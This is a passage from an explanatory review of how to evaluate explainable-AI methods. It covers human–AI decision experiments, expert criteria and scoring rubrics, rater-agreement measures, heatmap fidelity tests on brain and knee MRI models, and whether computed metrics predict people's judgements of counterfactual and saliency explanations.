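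People with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an effect size of −0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the first, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, with an effect size of −0.23 when compared with the better of the two alone. Providing explanations made no significant difference in that analysis.

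In the 2026 data, AI helped people more in experiments where it gave explanations, but this doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger improvement. The finding compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have used better models or more suitable tasks. It also measures improvement over people with no AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

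Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest a reason for the disappointing results. They found that in the 74 studies from the 2024 analysis, a typical participant made 30 decisions in one session and never learned which were right. Only ten studies gave participants the correct answers as they went along.

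When people had explanations but no such feedback, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (+0.30), though the uncertainty interval included zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

A nurse could still plausibly learn to treat a SHAP chart with nearly balanced bars as a warning, but only by finding out what later happened to such patients. A one-hour experiment without feedback would not detect this benefit, and nurses would not gain it in a hospital that never told them the outcomes.

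### Whether usefulness is all that matters

Jesus and colleagues come close to saying that only an explanation's effect on decisions is worth measuring. They argue that measures of fidelity, stability and clarity do little to show whether an explanation will help with a real task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman hold that explanations are valuable only insofar as they improve decisions. The fraud analysts' misplaced confidence is a good reason to test decisions directly instead of relying on what users say.

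Guo, Ustun and Hullman's method also applies to explanations for auditors, because it treats an audit as another decision. In their example, the auditor judges whether developers trained a model on toxic comments, and the payoff is 1 for a correct answer. Explanations that listed five features from inside the model raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. The auditor was a language model, so the example shows how to apply the method but not how much explanations help human auditors.

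Their answer works only if evaluators test each use separately. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation highlights would pass a test with nurses but mislead an auditor.

Appeals are harder to fit into the payoff account because the result depends on whose payoff counts. Suppose a company gives rejected job applicants a convincing but false reason, and fewer of them appeal. The company saves money, so the explanation succeeds by its measure, but the applicants lose their chance to challenge the real reason. Fidelity therefore matters here even if it improves none of the company's decisions.

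Explanations may also be valuable for what they teach. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, argues that they should help experts keep learning and using their own expertise. An explanation that slows a trainee down at first could improve their later decisions, including those made without AI. Researchers would have to follow people for months to measure this.

Finally, experiments with people are usually too small to reveal rare errors. Suppose a fault like the asthma rule affects one patient in 200. A participant who sees 30 randomly chosen patients has an 86% chance of seeing none who are affected. A trial with 1,000 decisions would include about five affected patients, so an explanation that let doctors catch every such error would raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Researchers can plant errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, but only of kinds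 they have thought of. A developer with an accurate explanation of the whole model may find such a fault without a trial.

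## Criteria set by domain experts

Trials with real decisions are slow and expensive, so evaluators often ask experts what an explanation must offer to be of any use in their work. They can then score many explanations against these criteria. Even consulting experts is uncommon, though. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a review of 213 cardiac studies, of which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

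### Finding out what experts need

An expert's first answer is usually too vague to score, but interviews can make it more specific. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included two realistic scenarios. The clinicians saw the tool's alert and the three factors that contributed most to it, according to each of two explanation methods.

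To turn the transcripts into requirements, one researcher labelled each passage by the point it made, and another checked the labels. They settled disagreements by discussion, grouped the labels into themes and emailed the results to the participants, eight of whom replied. Ten of the 14 clinicians had asked for timely information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. One nurse said that length of stay was a poor factor to cite because staff already know that long stays bring complications.

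Task analysis can reveal needs that people forget to mention. The evaluator lists the steps of a job and notes what the person must decide at each step, what information they have and how much time they have. For the admission model, this might show that a triage nurse has 20 seconds to read an explanation and can start oxygen or call a doctor, but cannot admit patients.

Interviews tend to produce more requirements than anyone can use, and in a group discussion the most senior person may decide which to keep. The Delphi method avoids this by having each member of a panel of experts privately rate the importance of every proposed criterion, often from 1 to 9. The organisers send back a summary of the ratings with anonymous comments, and the members rate again. After two or three rounds, the organisers keep the criteria that pass a cut-off they fixed in advance, such as a rating of 7 or more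 from three-quarters of the panel. Some members may move towards the majority just to finish, and agreement about which qualities the experts want in an explanation doesn't show that those qualities will help them.

### A rubric for "something to act on"

Suppose a panel agrees that an explanation of the admission model should name something a clinician can act on. Raters could still interpret this differently, since one might count the patient's age and another might not. A rubric reduces the ambiguity by describing what earns each score. Here is an invented one:

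| Score | What the explanation offers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing a clinician could treat, check or investigate | "Age 79, arrived by ambulance" |
| 1 | A general area to look at, but no specific finding | "Abnormal vital signs" |
| 2 | A specific finding to treat, check or investigate | "Oxygen saturation 89%" |
| 3 | A specific finding, with enough context to choose the next step | "Oxygen saturation 89% (normal 95–100%), with shortness of breath" |

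To write the levels, the evaluator has to make choices that weren't apparent in the original wording. In this rubric, checking a reading counts as an action, because a doctor who suspects a faulty sensor should check it. The rubric doesn't require explanations to show a trend, although the intensive care clinicians wanted one. The triage model is given only one set of readings, so an explanation that showed a trend would describe something the model never used.

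The rubric also needs a rule for counterfactuals. Suppose the explanation is that the model would not have flagged the patient at a saturation of 96%. A nurse could probably raise the reading to 96% with an oxygen mask, and the flag might disappear, but the patient would be just as ill. The cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* valued counterfactuals because they suggested actions, but the researchers warn that counterfactuals need careful constraints before anyone bases treatment on them. The evaluator could score an explanation no higher than 1 if it encourages staff to correct a reading without looking for its cause.

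### Checking that raters agree

Several clinicians then score the same explanations independently, ideally without knowing which method produced each one. If their scores differ widely, the average is weak evidence about the explanations.

The simplest check is the percentage of explanations on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it in the same way that evaluators correct forward simulation scores for guessing:

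kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each pass 40 of 50 explanations and give the same verdict on 40 of them, or 80%. Two people who each passed 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, just below the 0.4 that researchers often treat as the start of moderate agreement.

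For a rubric with ordered levels, weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement. When there are more than two raters and the scores can be treated as numeric, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the explanations rather than from chance or differences between raters.

Bergomi and colleagues found low agreement between Italian clinicians who rated explanations for COVID-19 patients' cases. Two clinicians with similar experience, one from emergency medicine and one from infectious diseases, reviewed each case. They rated two statements from 1 to 6: that the explanation was intuitively understandable, and that it "helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand." None of the five pairs reached a weighted kappa of 0.4 for any of the three kinds of explanation.

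Part of the problem may be that clinicians rated the statements without a description of each level, so one clinician's 4 could have meant the same as another's 5. Practice cases and clearer wording can fix that. But the two specialties also seemed to prefer different explanations. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of cases, while the emergency doctors chose it in only 44% and preferred AraucanaXAI's rules in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the rules because they resembled emergency doctors' mental flowcharts. The overall average hides this difference, so anyone choosing an explanation for a triage desk should look at the emergency doctors' ratings separately.

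### Five criteria for medical images

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) combined expert judgement with computed tests in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. Their Clinical XAI Guidelines contain five criteria. Two are for choosing the form of explanation, such as a heatmap, a rule or a set of similar cases, and three are for choosing the technique, which is the algorithm that produces it. The last column shows how they judged 16 common heatmap algorithms.

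| Criterion | What it requires | What it chooses | Verdict on heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understandability | Clinicians need no technical knowledge to follow the explanation | Form | Met |
| Clinical relevance | The explanation fits the way clinicians reason about a case | Form | Partly met |
| Truthfulness | The explanation reflects how the model reached its output (fidelity) | Technique | Not met |
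| Informative plausibility | The explanation looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong | Technique | Not met |
| Computational efficiency | The explanation arrives while the clinician can still use it | Technique | Mostly met |

This division saves the experts' time because clinicians can judge a form of explanation once, from sketches, before anyone has written the software. Developers can then rely largely on computation to compare the algorithms that produce that form.

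The clinical side of the guidelines came mostly from neurosurgeons. One neurosurgeon working with the team helped choose heatmaps as a form of explanation that doctors could understand. Thirty neurosurgeons then took an online survey built around a prototype that graded brain tumours from MRI scans and showed a heatmap with each result. Five of them also gave interviews, and seven wrote comments.

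The surgeons understood that the bright areas influenced the model's output, but they couldn't see why. "Why were these very specific components important?" one asked. A doctor reading a scan first finds the important features and works out what is wrong with them, then reasons towards a diagnosis. A heatmap covers only half of the first step, because it shows where to look but doesn't describe what is there. The surgeons imagined better explanations, such as a description in a radiologist's language, a scoring system or a set of rules. Jin and colleagues therefore judged heatmaps only partly relevant, whatever algorithm produced them.

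### How the heatmaps failed

Jin and colleagues tested the algorithms on grading brain tumours and on finding tears in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. In both tasks the model used several kinds of MRI scan for each patient.

A deletion test measured truthfulness against a baseline of deleting parts of the scans in random order. A score of 0 means that the heatmap did no better than a random one, and the maximum is 1. The algorithms scored between −0.03 and 0.53 on brain tumour scans and between −0.05 and 0.00 on knee scans.

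A second test compared the importance of each kind of scan in the heatmaps with how much the model relied on it. The correlations were between 0.46 and 0.72 for tumours but between −0.52 and 0.35 for knees, so some heatmaps tended to rank the kinds of scan in the wrong order. The team also made artificial tumour images in which they knew which features the model used, and no algorithm averaged above 0.5 out of 1 on these.

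The algorithms clearly failed on knees, but the tumour results are harder to judge because Jin and colleagues set no pass mark beforehand. They acknowledge that no benchmark exists and that the standard may depend on the task. They concluded that all 16 algorithms failed because none did well on both tasks, but they tested only 12 of them on knees. One of the four they left out, Guided GradCAM, had tied for the best score in the deletion test on tumours. Their conclusion is therefore too strong for those four, although nothing suggests that they would have done better on knees. The rankings may also have depended on what replaced the deleted parts, as they did for Picard and colleagues.

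To assess informative plausibility, Jin and colleagues asked whether doctors could tell right outputs from wrong ones by checking whether a heatmap highlighted what they would highlight. Many researchers instead give a heatmap credit for the match itself. Jin and colleagues' criterion is closer to what doctors need, since many of them already check AI advice by asking whether the explanation looks sensible.

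They couldn't rely on the surgeons' ratings for this because the surgeons disagreed about how good the heatmaps were. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.528, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Fleiss' kappa, another such measure, was 0.009, hardly better than chance. The two values probably differ because Fleiss' kappa counts near misses as complete disagreement, while alpha can count them as partial agreement. The team therefore calculated how much of each heatmap fell inside the area that a person with medical training had marked, giving more weight to the more important kinds of scan. This score correlated with the surgeons' average ratings at 0.59, so it is a rough substitute for their judgement.

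On tumours, the difference in scores between right and wrong predictions was largest for Occlusion, an algorithm that covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Its median score was 0.55 when the model was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. This difference was statistically significant, but the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from a single heatmap whether the model was right. On knees, no algorithm scored significantly higher when the model was right. The researchers judged failure by eye, from the amount of overlap in the plots. That seems reasonable for results this poor, but borderline results would need a standard set in advance, such as the share of wrong outputs that doctors must be able to catch.

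GradCAM took less than a second to explain a brain scan, while one method of estimating SHAP-style scores took over half an hour.

### What clinicians say and what they do

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table includes only studies that measured the quality directly.

| Quality | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
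| --- | --- | --- |
| Actionability | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understandability | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Effect on diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, chiefly resistance to wrong AI output | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Explanations did best on actionability, which the rubric above also requires. But the studies assessed it with measures such as ratings of usefulness and fit with clinical work, which reflect what clinicians expect to do. In one hospital, 45 emergency physicians used a chest X-ray model with heatmaps during their normal work, and it did not change their diagnoses. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

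Both studies with positive safety results used explanations that made clinicians weigh alternatives. One study gave clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases.

The evidence base is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. Still, the review offers some support for judging the form of an explanation first. Ten radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans found attribution maps hard to interpret and of little clinical use. In a separate study of the same task, seven radiologists responded well to explanations built from clinical concepts and scored the scans more accurately. This is what one would expect from the neurosurgeons' complaint about heatmaps, though seven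 people are too few to settle the matter.

### Different uses need different criteria

Criteria that suit a triage nurse may not suit an auditor. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria, from 1 to 5, for several uses of AI. The table gives the two groups' combined averages for six of the criteria and three of the uses.

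| The explanation... | Supporting a decision | Learning what the AI can do | Auditing the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is true of the model | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| conveys how certain the AI is | 4.31 | 4.24 | 4.06 |
| is easy to understand | 4.07 | 4.24 | 3.60 |
| helps the user choose an action | 3.97 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| covers everything the AI uses | 3.34 | 3.45 | 4.28 |
| fits what the user already knows | 3.43 | 3.69 | 3.27 |

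Specialists rated completeness near the bottom for supporting a decision and near the top for auditing, while actionability showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who applied the actionability rubric to explanations for auditors would therefore be measuring something of minor importance. For improving a model, specialists rated stability second only to fidelity.

These ratings are opinions about imagined tasks. The specialists knew about explanations, not about medicine or lending, and each considered only one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between applications, but with about seven specialists for each, they could easily have missed one. The online workers, who considered only investment, cared much more than the specialists about explanations tailored to their own needs, which suggests that specialists are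 a poor substitute for users. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights in a total score.

In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) propose assessing explanations for computer security analysts by the expertise they require, their type (text, table or image), their coherence with what the analyst knows, and their actionability. All of these can be scored except type, which only describes the explanation. They rated actionability as low for explanations of suspicious events in system logs and low to medium for explanations of malware detection. They interviewed one expert for each of these tasks, so they could not check agreement between raters.

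### When experts reward their own beliefs

Coherence means the same as plausibility, and the malware interview shows a risk of using it as a criterion. The expert, who had over ten years' experience, saw the ten features that each of eight explanation methods ranked as most important. The expert immediately said they would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images in the file first, and discard the rest.

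All eight lists described the same classifier. The expert's knowledge of malware was a reason to expect certain features to matter, but it could not show which ones this classifier used. If the classifier had relied on other features, the expert's rule would have kept the inaccurate lists and rejected the accurate ones. It would also have rejected SHAP's list, which the expert found interesting because it included a feature they had never considered a sign of malware.

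Clinicians have the same tendency. Twelve of the 14 whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed connected trust with how well the AI matched their own thinking, and a senior doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth." This preference could do no harm in that study because every alert was correct, but it could do harm with a flawed model. Most doctors would give a lower rating to a true explanation that revealed the pneumonia model's asthma rule, while a false one that mentioned only age and breathing rate would look sensible.

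People who answered Liao and colleagues' survey rated coherence, or agreement with what they already knew, as one of the least important qualities of an explanation. It may still influence how they judge a real explanation. Even if an evaluator doesn't measure coherence, it may affect the scores for the other qualities.

One remedy is to have clinicians rate relevance and agreement separately, with one item on whether the explanation identifies something to act on and another on whether they would have used the same finding. A heatmap that highlights the hospital's name on a scan should score low on agreement and high on relevance, because it gives the doctor a reason to ignore the output. One of the neurosurgeons made this distinction about a heatmap that highlighted areas outside the tumour. The surgeon would not trust such a system, but added, "I would be very reassured that the system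 is telling me that."

Raters may find it hard to judge understandability and helpfulness separately. In the hospitalisation study, ratings of the two tended to rise together. Clear explanations may have been more helpful, but a good overall impression could also have raised both scores. Jin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking clinicians whether a form of explanation is relevant in general, not whether a particular heatmap highlights what they expected. They also require an algorithm to pass the truthfulness test before anyone considers its plausibility.

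Evaluators should also include cases in which they know the model is wrong. The hospitalisation study did so, which is how it found that the clinicians were ready to accept wrong predictions. Evaluators need to choose such cases carefully. The two clinicians in that study who thought aloud seemed to find the misclassified patients much harder to judge, so some of their agreement with the model may have reflected reasonable uncertainty about borderline patients.

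A model with a planted flaw allows a more direct test, because the evaluator knows what a true explanation would contain. Clinicians could score two explanations of the same output, one that reveals the flaw and one that gives a plausible medical reason instead. If they score the false explanation higher for relevance, the rubric rewards plausibility and needs rewriting.

Experts with different needs may still disagree. Some of the intensive care clinicians thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, who can rely on experience. A score averaged over both groups might describe an explanation that suits neither, so evaluators should report scores by role and experience as well as overall.

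## Do computed scores predict what people understand and value

Software can score thousands of explanations overnight. If those scores predicted the results of interviews, rubrics and trials, evaluators could skip most of these tests, which take up people's time. Until recently, evidence on whether they do came mainly from image heatmaps, where people can often work out the answer from the picture itself. Two studies from March 2026 tested other kinds of explanation.

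### Setting fidelity at known levels

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the fidelity of explanations in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They generated curves of 200 points, each containing a 30-point stretch with either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated classifier used only that stretch. Participants saw each curve with a heatmap over it and predicted which class the classifier would choose. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

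Because the classifier was simulated, the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly. They made heatmaps less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, about 21 of the 30 highlighted points still lay in the correct region.

The researchers randomly assigned 200 people with university degrees to one of four levels of correctness. Each person made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The table shows the results without feedback, where guessing would score 50%.

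| Correctness of the heatmaps | People | Correct predictions | Corrected for guessing | People who described the rule correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 38% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 25% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 9% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 5% | 2 |

People with 70% correct heatmaps scored 14.6 percentage points lower than people with fully correct ones, and did little better than guessing. Lowering correctness further, to 55%, made no clear difference, and the data ruled out an additional drop in scores of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and a plausible range from a drop of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7. That comparison matters to developers because competing explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

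The averages also obscure large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Reducing correctness therefore mainly lowered the number of people who could predict well, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

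Of the 23 people who predicted well, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, and others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding what the classifier was doing.

The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the 70% correct ones were useless or misleading. It also tested only one kind of error, highlights shifted sideways. But the test favored fidelity in one respect, because fidelity was known and didn't have to be estimated. Evaluators of real models must estimate it with scores that often disagree, and Saifullah and colleagues found two fidelity measures that had no correlation with the others. The link between such estimates and people's understanding may well be weaker than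 the one in this study.

### Measures for counterfactual explanations

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared computed scores with people's opinions. Counterfactuals need their own measures because they propose changes to the input instead of scoring its parts. The basic requirement is validity, meaning that the proposed change alters the model's output. All the counterfactuals in the study were valid, and the researchers scored them on seven further measures.

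The last column of the table applies each measure to an invented counterfactual for the admission model, in which the patient has higher oxygen saturation and a lower breathing rate.

| Measure | What it calculates | Better score | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Low | 2 |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes, with features on a common scale | Low | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
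| Closeness | Average distance from the altered case to the five most similar cases in the training data | Low | 0.9 |
| Diversity | How little the changed features reveal about one another | High | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new output according to the model, times its probability according to a second model | High | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Trust score | Distance to similar cases in the nearest other class ÷ distance to similar cases in the new class | High | 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 |
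| Completeness | Share of the five largest SHAP scores that belongs to the changed features | High | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 |

Improving some of these measures can worsen others. For example, changing more features makes sparsity worse but can improve completeness. The trust score does not measure people's trust.

The researchers generated counterfactuals for three models, which predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person had, and whether a patient had heart disease. They chose 85 counterfactuals that covered a wide range of scores. Each of 167 people recruited online rated 12 of them on five qualities, including understandability and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings into a combined score for each counterfactual.

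### Weak and inconsistent correlations

Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven measures had almost no correlation with the combined rating (between -0.1 and 0.1). The seventh, the trust score, had a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings.

Some correlations were much larger within single datasets, but they did not hold across datasets. For mushrooms, several measures, including sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity, correlated with ratings such as satisfaction at −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated with several ratings at 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was statistically significant. The researchers calculated 126 correlations within datasets, so about six would have looked significant by chance.

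Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but it may mean the opposite. Their rating scale ran from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), and they don't mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, a negative correlation means that people liked explanations with higher scores on the measure. The main conclusion holds either way. Diversity correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, so people seem to have preferred varied changes in one dataset and related changes in the other.

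The study had many participants but only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a measure good enough to replace human ratings would have shown a correlation that large. This seems right, but the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.4, and a measure with that correlation might still help evaluators discard the worst explanations before a user study.

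The ratings also limited how well any measure could predict them. Individual participants agreed poorly with each other, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable. The explanations all came from a single method and received similar combined scores, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4, which left little variation to predict.

### Adding more measures

Researchers often report several measures together, hoping to give a fuller picture. To test this, Liedeker and colleagues used all 127 combinations of the seven measures to predict the ratings, with five types of statistical model. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every explanation the average rating. The best type, a random forest, had an average R² of −0.47, so its predictions were worse than using the average rating.

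Predictions of satisfaction with the heart disease explanations were somewhat more accurate. The best combination used three measures and had an R² of 0.33, but adding more measures made the predictions worse. The 0.33 is probably an overestimate, because it was the best result from 127 attempts.

This result is a good reason not to assume that seven scores are better than three, but it can't show that the other four are redundant. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that the measures don't provide complementary information. With only 25 explanations, each model was trained on about 20 and tested on the other five. A model with seven measures and 20 examples can easily fit random noise, so adding a measure can make predictions worse even if it contains useful information.

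### Whether people rate different qualities separately

Another problem is that the five ratings participants gave each case were strongly correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. Participants rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. In a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation, the first component captured 74.1%. It would have captured about 20% if the five ratings had been unrelated, and 100% if they had been perfectly correlated.

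A questionnaire with five dimensions may therefore measure one overall impression five times. The accuracy question is especially informative because it concerns the model, not the explanation. Someone who doubted a prediction may also have given its explanation low marks on every other question. The ratings could also be correlated because some people gave high marks to everything, or because the method produced counterfactuals that really were good or bad in every respect.

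Some evidence suggests that people can separate the qualities. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed how 196 people rated 30 counterfactuals on seven qualities, after excluding ten others for unreliable answers. They had altered some of the counterfactuals to make their quality vary more. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying influences that could explain the ratings, suggested three. Ratings of feasibility, consistency, trust, fairness and completeness largely rose and fell together, while understandability was mostly separate and complexity was almost unrelated to the main group.

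However, both exceptions may partly result from how the researchers asked the questions. They defined understandability as understanding the *phrasing* of the explanation, mainly to identify people with poor English. The complexity scale ran from "too simple" to "too complex", with the best answer in the middle. People disliked both extremes, and an ordinary correlation can miss this kind of relationship. So the study shows that people can distinguish wording from other qualities, but it gives less reason to think that they separate trust from feasibility.

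To show that ratings measure two distinct qualities, an evaluator could change one quality and check that mainly its rating changes. For example, some nurses could see "oxygen saturation 89%" and others "SpO₂ 89%, +0.20 log-odds". The two versions are consistent, but the second is harder to read. Nurses who see it should rate understandability lower and plausibility about the same. If both ratings are equally lower, the nurses are probably reporting a general impression.

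Ratings should also match other evidence about the same quality. Compared with rated satisfaction, rated understandability should better predict comprehension test scores, and rated trust should better predict whether people follow the AI. The ratings in Baer and colleagues' experiment did poorly by this standard. Five ratings, including how well people thought they understood the AI, correlated at 0.65 to 0.83 with each other but at most 0.24 with the accuracy of people's predictions. The dimensions should also remain distinct in a new group of people, and after the evaluator subtracts each person's average rating to correct for generous and harsh raters.

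### What the image studies found

Earlier studies of heatmaps also found little agreement between computed scores and human results, though each measured something different. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an AI had labelled photographs correctly. They compared people's accuracy with three scores for how well a heatmap overlapped a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for one heatmap method on everyday images, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases.

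These results provide little evidence about fidelity, because overlap with a human's box tests plausibility. *AttributionLab* (2023) classes such overlap as agreement with human intuition. The correlations also covered only images that the AI had labelled correctly, so they can't show whether heatmaps with better overlap helped people catch mistakes.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested fidelity more directly, using forward simulation with 1,150 people and six heatmap methods. In one task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, and several methods helped people discover this. GradCAM, the best method, raised accuracy by about a third compared with no explanation. Three methods also helped significantly with identifying leaves, but none helped with telling two kinds of fox apart. The deletion score did not predict which methods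 would help, and some of the least useful ones scored best. But six methods and three tasks give only 18 data points, and a third of those come from the fox task, where no method helped.

A computed measure of how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked was a better predictor. The more similar they looked, the less the heatmaps helped. If the heatmaps highlight both foxes' ears, the viewer still doesn't know what about the ears matters. The neurosurgeons had the same complaint about tumour heatmaps. So software can sometimes predict whether an explanation will help, but this score depends heavily on the task and doesn't measure whether the heatmap is true.

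*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) examines computed scores and participants' performance and opinions in one experiment. Each of 166 information technology graduates saw one of three kinds of heatmap and estimated how often a model classified each type of object correctly.

| Way of judging | Which method did best |
| --- | --- |
| Seven computed measures | Guided Backpropagation, on four of the seven |
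| People's estimates of the model's accuracy | GradCAM, with an average error of 18.1 points, against 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME |
| Trust and satisfaction | No significant difference |

GradCAM had an advantage in presentation, because its heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph while Guided Backpropagation's had no background. Kares and colleagues also checked whether better scores went with better estimates within each method. Of 12 statistically significant relationships, five went in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. But the experiment used only 12 types of object, and the analysis did not account for some being easier to judge than others, so these surprising results may reflect the particular objects more than the measures.

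In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) showed 62 people only the parts of face photographs that each explanation method ranked highest, and asked whether each face was happy or angry. People did consistently best with Guided Backpropagation, but when the researchers gave the AI model the same partial images, no method was clearly best. The task tested whether people could recognize facial expressions, not whether they understood the model. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges, which may make expressions easy to recognize regardless of what the model was using.

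Another possibility is to train new measures on human judgements, as Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) propose in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*. They warn that such a measure might not work on new data, or might learn superficial patterns. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) offers data for this purpose on how easily people can interpret individual units inside image models. These data had no meaningful relationship with how rarely a unit becomes active, which is one obvious candidate for a measure.

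### Fidelity that users do not notice

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment seems to count against the argument that fidelity is worth having even if users never notice it. One group saw heatmaps from separate software that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture and doesn't use the AI model. On everyday images, this group judged the AI's labels correctly about as often (72.1% of the time) as people who saw GradCAM heatmaps (72.6%), which are computed from the model.

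If users can't tell whether an explanation is accurate, somebody else has to check. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to decide which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A developer who looked for a fault using one of the heatmap methods that failed the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) would be wasting their time, however helpful the heatmaps seemed.

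People can also fail to notice when unfaithful explanations mislead them. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, lower heatmap fidelity damaged people's predictions much more than their confidence. With 70% correct heatmaps, the group's predictions were close to guesswork, yet 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown fully correct heatmaps.

Small errors can also matter if they are all in the same direction. Suppose the explanations in a lender's decision letters consistently understate the influence of an applicant's postcode by half. No applicant would notice this from a single letter, but an auditor who added up the attributions from 10,000 decisions would badly underestimate the role of postcodes.

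These are good reasons to want fidelity, but weaker reasons to pursue a slightly better fidelity *score*. The score may measure something else, and nobody has shown that a gain of a few points helps users. A developer who reports such a gain can reasonably claim progress on that measure, but needs to test the explanations with people before claiming that they will understand the model better.

The experiments also did not test flawed models, for which fidelity may matter most. Baer and colleagues' simulated classifier always followed the correct rule, so a correct heatmap was right about both the classifier and the task. An explanation of a flawed model, such as the one that learned the asthma rule, can be right about the model and wrong about the task, or the reverse. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately, which would show whether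 people recognize a flaw when an accurate explanation reveals it.

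## Combining the scores into one verdict

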